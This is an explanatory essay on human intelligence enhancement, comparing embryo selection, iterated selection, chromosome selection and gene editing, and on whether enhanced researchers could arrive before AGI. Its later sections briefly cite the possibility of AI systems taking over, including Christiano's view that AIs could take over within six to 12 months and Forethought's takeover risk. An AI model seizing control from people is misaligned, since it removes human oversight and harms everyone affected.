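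Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points, and ten rounds less than 130. They again assumed a score with an accuracy of 0.71. At Herasight's claimed 0.45, the gains shrink by more than a third:

| Rounds of choosing one in ten | Shulman and Bostrom | With Herasight's claimed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
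| 5 | Less than 65 | Less than 41 |
| 10 | Less than 130 | Less than 82 |

The figures for several rounds are upper limits because selection uses up the variation it works on. Once every embryo has the better version of a variant, selection can gain nothing more from that variant. The score also becomes less accurate, because each round of genetic shuffling separates some of its variants from the nearby ones that actually affect intelligence. Animal breeders correct for this by measuring each new generation, but intelligence cannot be measured in an embryo.

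Breeding from a few embryos would also mean inbreeding, which brings out harmful recessive variants. A laboratory could avoid this by starting with many donors, but the children would then be only distantly related to the couple raising them. Gwern Branwen suggests in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that a final cross with the parents' own cells would restore the relationship but lose much of the gain. If the laboratory's line were 60 points above average, a child with one parent from that line and one average parent would gain about 30. Branwen guesses that the whole process would cost between $1 million and $100 million, too much to repeat for every couple.

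### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Step 2 is the main technical obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Biologists have bred mice from eggs they made from stem cells. By the end of 2025, nobody had reported doing the same with human cells. Researchers at Kyoto University had grown human stem cells into large numbers of egg and sperm precursors, but not into mature eggs or sperm.

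In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a shortcut for making eggs from skin cells. They put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei had been removed, then prompted the eggs to discard half their chromosomes. Of the 82 eggs they made, about 9 percent grew into early embryos after fertilisation, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method uses up one donated egg for each new egg, so it would not supply the large numbers of eggs that repeated selection needs. In an undated forecast that the Forum entry cites, the median respondent on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm by 2033.

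New eggs and sperm also need the right epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks on DNA that helps control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different patterns, and an embryo needs both to develop normally. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck for large genetic gains is producing this state in a laboratory cell. Biologists do not fully understand which marks matter or how to set them.

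*Meiosis is all you need*, by Metacelsus, proposes repeated selection without embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. A laboratory could put cells through meiosis, keep the highest-scoring ones, fuse them in pairs and start again. It would have to get the epigenetic marks right only once, at the end. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could shift a score by more than ten standard deviations (SDs) in a few months for roughly $100,000, but only if someone learns to keep human cells growing in a dish after meiosis.

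### Choosing whole chromosomes

Ordinary embryo selection is weak partly because it chooses among existing combinations of chromosomes. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome, and an embryo that inherits the better copy of one usually inherits the worse copy of another. A laboratory that could assemble an embryo one chromosome at a time could choose the better copy of each one.

An embryo has 44 chromosomes besides the two sex chromosomes. If all 44 contribute equally to the variation in a score, choosing the better of two copies for each one raises the total by 0.56 × √44, or 3.7 SDs of the score. With an accuracy of 0.45, that is about 25 IQ points from just two parents. Branwen's estimate is similar, at about two SDs of the trait. If a laboratory could choose each chromosome from ten copies, using more donors, the gain would be 1.54 × √44, or about 10 SDs of the score and nearly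 70 points.

In December 2025, Petris (2025), in *High-fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination*, reported moving a human chromosome into a special "assembly" cell, altering it there, and using it to replace the matching chromosome in another human cell with minimal genetic damage. This brings the method closer, but an embryo might need more than 20 replacements, and each would have to leave the cell healthy.

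In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen says that choosing chromosomes might largely avoid the epigenetic problem, though it might also prove infeasible. Chromosomes from natural sperm or eggs already have the right epigenetic marks, but reading the DNA of a sperm or egg destroys the cell. Ordinary body cells are easier to work with because a laboratory can read some and use others with the same chromosomes, and *Chromosome identification methods* suggests that selecting from them could achieve quite a lot. But their chromosomes have the wrong marks for starting an embryo, so laboratories do not yet have a source of chromosomes that are both easy to read and ready to use.

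### Editing hundreds of variants

Selection can only rearrange variants that the donors already have. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of a cell that will become one, so the child can pass the change on. Using existing data, the essay *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above the parents' average, while an embryo with 500 edits would be about 50 points above it. Extra embryos soon add almost nothing, whereas each edit adds about a tenth of a point on average.

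The best-known attempt to edit human embryos changed a single gene. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had injected the editing tool CRISPR into embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Three children were born, and the essay describes them as healthy six years later. But his edits did not reproduce the natural protective variant he was aiming for, and they differed between cells of the same embryo.

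This method could make perhaps five edits, according to the essay, whose writer runs a company working on the problem. Too many editing molecules would kill the cell, and after the first day it has divided, so later edits may leave different cells with different DNA. Five edits would raise intelligence very little. Even if each added 0.3 IQ points, a large effect for one common variant, the total would be 1.5 points, much less than the gain from choosing among ten embryos.

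The essay therefore proposes editing stem cells in a dish. A laboratory would make some edits, let the cells multiply, read their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat. Checking is essential because the risk of damage grows with each edit. Without it, 500 edits that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious damage would leave about 40 percent of the cells damaged.

The edited cell then has to become an embryo. Stem cells lose the ability to form a complete organism soon after scientists remove them from an embryo and grow them. The essay's writer hopes this problem can be solved with work by Sergiy Velychko and colleagues, who reported in December 2023 that changing one amino acid in a protein used to make stem cells produced a more powerful kind of cell. According to the essay, the technique seemed to work in all mammals, including humans, but its value for editing depends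 on whether it works as well in primates as the early data suggest.

Editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, which selection does not. A variant in the score may only be a marker for a neighbour that has the effect, and changing the marker alone would do nothing. If ten neighbouring variants almost always occur together and only one matters, editing one at random gives on average a tenth of the benefit of editing the right one. Better data can narrow the choice, and the essay allows for this uncertainty, but nobody has tested the variants it lists by editing them.

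### Benson-Tilsen's 50 points

Benson-Tilsen estimates the gain from any method by multiplying how far it moves the score by how well the score predicts intelligence. He notes that existing scores explain more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, and rounds this down to a ninth. The correlation is the square root of a ninth, or one third. If a laboratory raises an embryo's score by 10 SDs:

gain = 10 × ⅓ = 3.3 SDs of IQ, or about 50 points

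This would give average parents a child with an expected IQ of 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 now reaches, but only if the laboratory can move the score that far and produce a healthy child. If the variants' effects are 22 percent smaller within families, as Howe and colleagues found, the gain falls from 50 points to 39. If Herasight's accuracy of 0.45 is right, the gain is 68 points instead of 50.

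The estimate also assumes that the effects keep adding up. Only about one person in 10²³ would have a score 10 SDs above average by chance, so nobody has ever had one. But the score leaves out most of what makes people differ in intelligence, so even a score that high predicts an IQ of 150, which is well within the human range. The estimate is therefore a smaller extrapolation than 10 SDs suggests.

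It also falls well short of Benson-Tilsen's goal of many people 7 SDs above average. With a correlation of a third, getting the average child there would take 21 SDs of selection. Children with the same score would still vary, but only about one in 20,000 of those with an expected IQ of 150 would reach 7 SDs. Producing many such people would require a more predictive score or several times as much selection.

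### Hsu's 100 standard deviations

Stephen Hsu's estimate is 30 times as large, at 10,000 variants, though it has large error bars. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he argues that if only a few variants affected IQ, each would have a large effect and would have been easy to find. Searches have found no common variant that changes IQ by even one point, so he concludes that thousands must be involved.

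Suppose each of these 10,000 variants is a coin toss that comes up favourable half the time. The average person has 5,000 favourable variants. The SD of the number of favourable variants is half the square root of 10,000, or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 SDs. Hsu's article uses a rougher figure of about 100 variants per SD, which would halve the answer to 50 SDs.

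Because differences in DNA account for only part of the variation in IQ, Shulman put the standard deviation (SD) of the genetic part at about 10 points instead of 15 in the discussion of *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*. A gain of 100 SDs would then add 1,000 points, still giving an IQ of about 1,100. But the result depends heavily on the number of genetic variants, and Hsu had earlier suggested a gain of 30 to 40 SDs, or 300 to 400 points by Shulman's conversion. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit for this kind of improvement between 100 and 300 points.

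The calculation produces such large numbers because people differ so little in how many favourable variants they have. On the coin-toss model, the cleverest person alive would be about 6 SDs above average and have around 5,300 favourable variants, while someone equally far below average would have 4,700. Everyone researchers could ever test falls within this narrow range, and Hsu extends the straight line they found there to 10,000.

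Even a slight departure from a linear relationship could make the largest predictions far too high. For example, gains in intelligence might level off, so that x SDs of predicted improvement produce only 20 × (1 − e^(−x/20)) SDs. A person with a predicted IQ of 145 would then have an IQ of 142, a difference that researchers would struggle to detect. Benson-Tilsen's 50-point gain would shrink to 46 points, and Hsu's 100 SDs would shrink to 20. This curve is invented, but it shows why evidence from living people can support a predicted gain of 50 points much better than one of 1,000.

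There is some evidence that the effects of genetic variants add up linearly within the normal range. Readers defending Hsu in *SRG 4*, a discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that adding up these effects explains most of the genetic variation in traits such as height. Shulman had a good answer, which was that studies of a rare favourable variant mostly measure what the first copy does, because few of the people who have it have two copies. At a frequency of 5 percent, people with one copy outnumber people with two by 38 to one. Hsu's ideal genome would be full of second copies and of variants that improve the same biological process as each other, and these might add nothing.

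An IQ of 1,000 also has no meaning as a rank, because no population could be large enough to include someone 60 SDs above its average. Hsu acknowledges that it is "not at all clear" that IQ scores mean anything in this range, and claims only that such a person would be far more able than any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The most intelligent of 100 billion people should be a little under 7 SDs above average, so Hsu could be wrong about more than nine-tenths of the 100 SD improvement and still be right that people cleverer than anyone in history are possible.

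### Race cars and chickens

The biologist PZ Myers attacked Hsu's proposal in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*. He compared Hsu to a novice who designs a car by choosing every part for speed alone, including the seats and steering, and ends up with a car nobody would want to drive. Variants that affect intelligence also affect other things, so a person with all of Hsu's chosen variants might be seriously ill or not survive.

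Some of Myers's other objections are weaker. He took 10,000 variants to mean half of all human genes, but one gene can contain or be influenced by many variants. He also claimed that most of the variation in intelligence comes from education and opportunity. Twin and adoption studies in rich countries contradict this, though the Flynn effect shows that changes in environment can have large effects. His suggestion that society should spend more on children's nutrition and schools is sensible whether or not Hsu is right.

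Scott Alexander tested the race-car argument in *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016). Clever people are generally healthier, whereas they should be less healthy if intelligence came at the expense of other qualities. Someone with an IQ of 115 is 20 percent more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. One study attributed 95 percent of the link between intelligence and lifespan to genes. A study of 1.2 million Swedes found that more intelligent men were also physically fitter.

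This is good evidence that ordinary differences in intelligence do not come with serious drawbacks. It is less reassuring about large increases, because small side effects grow with the size of the gain. With the genetic correlation of −0.25 that Gusev reported, choosing among ten embryos hardly affects conscientiousness, because it raises IQ by less than one genetic SD. Raising IQ by 50 points, or about five genetic SDs, would lower the genetic component of conscientiousness by about 1.25 SDs. A laboratory could select for both traits, but it would need a reliable score for each and would have to accept a smaller gain in IQ.

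Alexander also conceded that harms might add up faster than benefits. He imagined ten genes that all protect the heart and can each be traded for intelligence. Giving up one might do no harm because nine remain, but giving up all ten could be fatal. He knew of no evidence that such cases exist, but thought the possibility should make people hesitate somewhere between an IQ of 150 and one of 300.

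Hsu supports his estimate by pointing to selective breeding, which has changed some plants and animals by as much as 30 SDs. Meat chickens have become more than four times as heavy since 1957. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that they have changed by about 40 SDs from their wild ancestors, equivalent to breeding a person 14 feet tall, and says that most of this change came from combining existing variants. This shows that a species can go far beyond its natural range without new mutations.

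The essay blames modern chickens' poor health on breeders who care only about productivity, and expects parents to choose differently. But Shulman pointed out that extreme growth was never useful to wild birds, so breeders could make easy gains that evolution had not. Intelligence was useful to human ancestors, so evolution may already have made many of the easy gains. Breeders also see every generation grow up and can stop using a line that becomes lame or infertile, whereas iterated embryo selection would go through ten generations without anyone seeing an adult.

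### Algernon's law

Shulman's point about easy gains is a version of what Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law, after the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an experimental treatment temporarily makes a man a genius. If intelligence helped people survive and have children, evolution should have favored changes that raise it. Any such change that evolution could have made but did not should therefore have some drawback.

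The law fits large, simple changes best. Readers of *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* discussed a family with a rare mutation that seemed to raise IQ by about 25 points but also made people start to go blind in their twenties. The finding comes from one family and may be wrong, but such a serious drawback would explain why the mutation had not spread.

The law is much weaker for small effects, because evolution is slow. If 15 extra IQ points had allowed people to raise 5 percent more children, a variant worth 0.3 points would have given an advantage of 0.1 percent and needed about 2,800 generations, or some 80,000 years, to spread from 20 to 80 percent of the population. New harmful mutations also keep appearing, and natural selection removes those with tiny effects very slowly. Selection in a laboratory could be much stronger than in nature.

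Benson-Tilsen lists other exceptions. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but the extra food would now cost very little. Alexander gives the example of larger heads, which made childbirth more dangerous before caesarean sections. People's goals also differ from what evolution selects for, and they might gladly accept slightly lower fertility in return for higher intelligence.

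These exceptions explain how gains with few drawbacks could exist, but not which variants offer them. A variant may have stayed rare because it used too much energy, which no longer matters, or because it weakened resistance to infection, which still does. The more variants a laboratory changes at once, the more likely it is to include some whose drawbacks still matter.

### Editing adult brains

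Adults could in principle have some of the same variants edited into their brain cells. They could consent, which an embryo cannot, and nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. But the editing would be harder, because an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, whereas an embryo can start as a single edited cell. Blood vessels in the brain keep out most large molecules, and the viruses that can carry editors inside have little room for them and may provoke an immune reaction. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby by correcting a single mutation in his liver, but the fatty particles they used to carry the editor naturally collect in the liver, not the brain.

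The edits would also have less effect in adults than in embryos. Many genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is developing and are inactive by adulthood, and adults are past some periods of easy learning. If each edit reached half the neurons and half its effect were still possible, edits that would add 50 points in an embryo would add about 12 in an adult. Editing tools can also damage DNA, and nobody can check billions of neurons and discard the damaged ones. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult editing is 2 to 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 points.

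Benson-Tilsen also considers transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into the brain, which is only about a tenth of one percent of the neurons already there. The surgery would be risky, and nobody knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality or get them to connect usefully. Another idea is to find signalling molecules that would restore the ability to learn that people have as children, but he says he has not studied it enough to know whether it makes sense.

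### Companies, laws and calls for a moratorium

Several American start-ups began working openly on germline editing in 2025. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by Cathy Tie, said it aimed to prevent serious inherited diseases. Preventive, led by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced $30 million in funding to study whether the technique can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. Both companies presented their work as disease prevention, while Bootstrap Bio has been more open about its interest in enhancement.

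None of them could legally start a trial in the United States. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any proposal to make heritable edits to human embryos, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban. Britain also forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Of the 96 countries whose policies researchers reviewed in 2020, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none expressly allowed it for general use.

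In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. They argued that it is unsafe and meets no clear medical need that other methods cannot. The argument about medical need is strong for most single-gene diseases, because couples can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. It does not apply to large gains in intelligence, which ordinary embryo selection cannot provide. But those gains would need hundreds of edits, which would make the safety problem most severe.

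Public opinion is another obstacle. The surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection* found that only 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF, which became much more favourable after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. But IVF had promised only a healthy baby, so her birth was enough to show that it worked. If a healthy baby were born after a laboratory had changed hundreds of genetic variants, that would show the method can produce healthy babies, but her parents would have to wait years to find out whether it had made her more intelligent.

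## Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

Even a baby with a perfectly edited genome would take about two decades to grow up. Stephen Hawking raised this objection when he spoke to Highfield in 2001, allowing 18 years. In that time, computers that double in performance every 18 months would improve 4,096-fold. If a laboratory had started a cohort in 2001, its members would now be about 24. The most gifted might be finishing their doctorates at a time when AI has begun to speed up its own development.

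### What an improvement buys

Under the catch-up formula, doubling human ability delays the date when machines catch up by one machine doubling time, however far behind they are. If machines are a thousandfold behind and their ability doubles every 18 months, they catch up in 15 years. If human ability also doubled every 25 years, they would catch up in 16 years.

This assumes that the improvement comes before the crossing. In the same example, a cohort conceived today would start doing research in about 25 years, ten years after machines had passed everyone else. Machines would have gone through almost seven more doublings by then, so the cohort would have to be 100 times as able as people are now to match them. Every further 18 months of delay would double the improvement they needed.

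Kitamura's model has a second crossing, at which AI matches the most that a person with a brain interface can do. If that limit were ten times the ability of a natural brain and the doubling time stayed the same, the second crossing would come five years after the first.

But genetic gains are measured in standard deviations (SDs), and nobody knows how to convert those into multiples of ability. Suppose instead that machines gain a steady one SD a year on the scale of human intelligence. The 7 IQ points that embryo selection might add would then delay machines overtaking people by about half a year. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 50 points would delay it by a little over three years, his goal of people 7 SDs above average by seven years, and Stephen Hsu's 100 SDs by a century. If machines gained five SDs a year, Hsu's 100 SDs would delay it by only 20 years, and embryo selection by about five weeks.

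Both rates are invented, because nobody has measured machine progress in standard deviations of human intelligence. The choice of scale matters a great deal for Hsu's estimate, but embryo selection gains very little time on any plausible scale.

The plan of Benson-Tilsen, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares only requires enhanced researchers to solve alignment, or find another way to avoid the danger, before anyone builds AGI. It depends on when those researchers could start work and when AGI would otherwise arrive.

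### From the laboratory to a research career

Hawking's 18 years cover childhood, but most scientists need a few more years of training, so 20 to 25 years from birth is a reasonable allowance. Exceptionally clever children might contribute sooner. *FAQ* (2026), an essay on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to help, puts the delay at at least 15 or 20 years.

The development time is harder to estimate. Embryo selection needs no development time because companies already sell it. Repeated selection needs eggs and sperm made from human stem cells, and the undated Metaculus forecast mentioned earlier put the first birth from such cells at 2033. Five to ten rounds of selection at six months each would add two and a half to five years. The table assumes that editing will take 10 to 20 years to develop. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of its *AI 2040* plan, a researcher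 who writes as kman said that germline engineering was "quite likely to work within the next couple decades".

| Route | First births or first users | Research careers begin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embryo selection | 2027 | 2047–2052 |
| Repeated selection | 2036–2039 | 2056–2064 |
| Editing hundreds of variants | 2037–2047 | 2057–2072 |
| Adult methods | 2046 or later, if they take two decades | Months or years after treatment |

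These dates leave no time for legal bans or failed experiments, and they depend on parents agreeing to go first. *FAQ* argues that genetic enhancement probably doesn't need testing from start to finish, because billions of living people already show what the variants do. That argument is good for small gains but weaker for a gain of 50 points, because nobody has ever had a genetic score that high. A careful regulator might want to see the first few children reach age ten before allowing thousands more, which would delay the larger cohorts by a decade.

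The first cohorts would also be small. If every American family using IVF selected embryos, this would add only about 10 to 17 children a year with IQs above 160. A stronger method could produce far more per thousand births, but few couples would use it at first. A co-author of *AI 2040* thought that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly, because most people would accept the technology only after the first children had grown up. He thought it very unlikely even in 60 years.

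Producing a few hundred brilliant researchers would require much less public acceptance than that. Whether they would be enough depends on whether alignment requires a handful of exceptional ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, or a great deal of ordinary work.

### Would adult methods be faster?

Enhancing adults seems faster because they could use the extra intelligence without having to grow up first. *FAQ* accepts this reasoning, and its writer would probably leave genetic work to join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, however, the writer thinks adult methods could also take decades.

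For treatments that alter adult brains, the delay would come from the experiments. Researchers can learn which genetic variants are associated with high intelligence by studying people who already carry them, but there are few adults with altered brains to study in the same way. Researchers would have to treat a volunteer, wait perhaps a year, and then find out whether the person had become more intelligent or only better at the tests. Each new version of the treatment might take months or years to develop. Ten successive versions that each took two years to build and test would take 20 years, almost as long as a child takes to grow up.

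Animal testing would help less in developing intelligence enhancements than it does in most medical research. It can show whether a treatment is safe, but no test of animal intelligence reliably predicts what would make a person better at mathematics. Stem-cell biologists, by contrast, can test most of their methods in animals or in a dish.

Money could shorten the search by paying for many experiments at once. *FAQ* says this funding is unlikely to come, because few patients might need such treatments, while many parents would like healthier children. The adult brain may also resist large changes. Kman, who once argued that gene editing might greatly increase adult intelligence, now calls that argument "very overly optimistic" and says it would need big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery. He still wants a huge project to look for those breakthroughs, and is starting an organisation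 to map possible methods.

Brain-computer interfaces have a head start because companies are already developing them for paralysed people. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why the plan ignored implants that could raise intelligence by 3 or 4 standard deviations. The author replied that he did not expect implants to do this, and the human trials so far give no reason to disagree.

### When forecasters expect AGI

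The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the earliest forecasts, which use two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A top-expert-dominating AI, the group's definition of AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

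Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's August update gives a simple version of the calculation, which uses the same catch-up formula. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, an extra speed of 1. The Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast, an extra speed of 19. If the extra speed doubles every five months, reaching 19 takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

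The estimate of today's speed-up could be badly wrong without changing the date much. A study by METR found that AI made programmers as little as 4 percent faster, though METR thought its method understated the effect. Starting from 4 percent would delay the Automated Coder only until spring 2030. Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would also delay the Automated Coder until early 2030.

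Other forecasters use different milestones. Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, the system must meet conditions that include passing a long Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reported that the median forecast in 2022 was 2041. By July 2026, the forecast shown in Metaculus's list of AGI questions was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a demanding milestone, an AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

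| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Brendan, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
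| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | Median of 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80 percent chance, so their forecast implies only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute warns that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

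Some forecasts have since shortened further. In November 2026, after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the changes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance that an AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, lower than the project's own figure. He would be surprised if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed down. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months.

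Ramez Naam disagreed the same month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He cites OpenAI and Google records of the work their AI systems do, which is messier than the tasks in most tests. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Five months is a short period, but these tasks are closer than benchmark tasks to the work an automated researcher would have to do. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt dates in 2027, but the forecasts would have to move about two decades later for the children in the table above to arrive in time.

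### What could be ready by each date

If AGI arrives in 2030, enhanced people will play no part in making it safe. A child conceived today would be two or three years old then, and no method of enhancing adults is close to working.

If AGI arrived in 2035, human enhancement would have had little effect by then. The oldest children from embryos that companies screened with polygenic scores would be about 15, but there were too few of them, and the scores were too weak, to make a noticeable difference. Researchers would have had less than nine years to develop methods for enhancing adults, so only an enormous project that started almost immediately would have a chance. *FAQ* concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, or by about 2041.

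If AGI arrived in 2050, children from embryos selected in 2027 would be 22 or 23. They could be starting research, but their average gain would be at most 7 IQ points. Children from repeated selection would have much larger gains, but they would be only 11 to 14 if the technology arrived on schedule, about a decade too young to be researchers. Adult methods would have had more than 20 years of development, so they might matter most in this case if any of them worked.

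### How long a pause would have to be

Only a very long pause in AI development could make up the difference. In the best-known recent plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough for the world to get ready. Even this delay would be too short for enhanced children to grow up, since a child conceived when it began would be nine when it ended.

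The plan's supporters have discussed longer delays, including an alternative called Plan S that aims for more than 25 years. A pause from 2030 to 2055 would give people born from today's embryo selection several years in research, but it would end before the first children of repeated selection finished their training. To use the stronger methods, governments would have to maintain the pause until about 2060 or 2070, through seven to ten American presidential elections.

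Another proposal is to destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that the wait depends less on every future government keeping its word. Its author estimates that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take ten to 20 years. By that estimate, if a 25-year agreement broke down in 2055, leading models would not return until 2065 or later. But the estimate assumes that AI will still need huge numbers of chips, which three decades of theoretical work could change.

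AI might speed up the biology during a pause. In *AI 2040*, the world has a decade with AI systems at roughly the human level, and one reader wondered why those systems had not solved adult gene editing by the end of it. Suppose AI made developing a genetic method ten times as fast, cutting 15 years of work to 18 months. Children would still need 22 years to grow up, so the total would fall from 37 years to about 24. An adult method would gain much more from the same help, although it would still take time to test whether volunteers had become cleverer.

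### Is it still worth starting?

Advocates of enhancement reply that nobody should be confident AGI will come so soon. *FAQ* argues that today's AI systems mostly copy knowledge people produced, and are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and at finding good new concepts. On this view, fast progress in the past does not show that researchers have most of the ideas AGI requires. AI also speeds up coding, but the essay doesn't consider coding the main obstacle to the most important research.

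The last point has become harder to defend. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Choosing among ideas differs from inventing a new field, so the argument may still be right. It supports uncertainty about AGI, but it is not a reason to expect a delay long enough for a particular group of children to grow up.

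The essay's stronger reply uses that uncertainty. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance of AGI arriving, and that enhanced people would otherwise make the world safe in 50 years. The chance of getting that far without AGI is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent. If more funding brought them forward by ten years, the chance would be 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9 percent. The funding would have reduced the risk by about 5 percentage points:

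| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI for 50 years | No AGI for 40 years | Benefit of arriving ten years sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.001% | 0.013% | 0.01 points |

*FAQ* describes its case of a 10 percent yearly chance as extremely aggressive, but Metaculus's current median, about six years away, implies nearly 11 percent a year. Unless that forecast is wrong, the essay's optimistic case, a gain of 5 points, is out of date.

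But a constant yearly chance is probably too pessimistic about the distant future. If AGI had not arrived by 2045, people would reasonably conclude that it was harder than they had thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving in the second half of the century, or 8 percentage points a decade if the chance were spread evenly. By their figures, bringing enhanced people forward by ten years would help more than in any row of the table.

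Each of these benefits is an upper limit, because the arithmetic assumes that AGI would kill everyone and that the enhanced people would certainly prevent it. If they had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, a benefit of 1 percentage point would shrink to a tenth of a point. Advocates can still say that raising the chance of human survival by even a tenth of a point is worth a great deal, and that very few people work on the problem. This is a reasonable case for spending some money on enhancement, but it doesn't show that enhancement is likely to arrive in time.

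They also argue that a pause helps only if people make progress on alignment during it, because otherwise the danger will be the same when it ends. In the same model, making a pause one year longer is worth exactly as much as having the enhanced people arrive one year sooner, so anyone who values the pause because it gives them time to arrive should value the biology too. A reader of *AI 2040* made this argument to one of its authors, who had said little about enhancement. The reader compared solving alignment to the ancient Greeks attempting a Moon landing, and thought the purpose of the extra time was to produce cleverer people.

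The author suggested other uses for the time. Governments could require companies to prove that their systems were safe, the public could become better at judging evidence, and inspectors could get reliable ways to monitor AI projects. All of these could produce results within a ten-year pause, but they would not be enough if the reader is right about how hard alignment is. The author also worried that enhanced people might race to build superintelligence themselves.

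### Making safe AI first

The opposite plan is to build safe AI as soon as possible and use it to speed up the biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, but also a risk that AI takes over. An AI that could make those advances without taking over might also solve the problems that have held up genetic enhancement.

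Another argument for this order is that a safe superintelligence could protect people against engineered diseases and other future technologies that might also destroy civilisation. If superintelligence came first, people would face the danger from it and then have help with the rest, rather than facing every danger alone. McAleese discusses this argument and objects that hurrying would leave less time to make the AI safe.

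He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He puts the risk from other future technologies at about 8 percent over the century, or roughly a tenth of a point a year. On these rough numbers, a year's delay removes about ten times as much risk as it adds.

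But the same numbers make enhanced people less important. If alignment researchers reduced the risk by one percentage point a year, it would fall from 50 percent to 15 in the 35 years before a genetically enhanced cohort could start work. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this assumption because they think today's researchers aren't making that kind of progress. If they are right, a delay achieves little without cleverer people, and building AI before they arrive would be fatal. McAleese thinks enhancement could be a reason to delay, but he expects that the first enhanced researchers will probably arrive too late if AI progress is fast. He suggests work that could begin now, such as breaking alignment into smaller problems that many moderately talented people can solve.

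If people already alive can solve alignment, making safe AI first would delay biological enhancement only a little. Suppose safe AI arrived in 2035 and developed a strong genetic method in two years. The first children would be born in 2038 and could start research between 2058 and 2063, about as soon as in the more optimistic cases without AI's help. A method for adults could be ready decades earlier than without AI. By then nobody would need enhanced people to make AI safe. People might still want greater intelligence for its own sake, or to understand what AI was doing, but on Hawking's numbers they would be too late to stay ahead of it.
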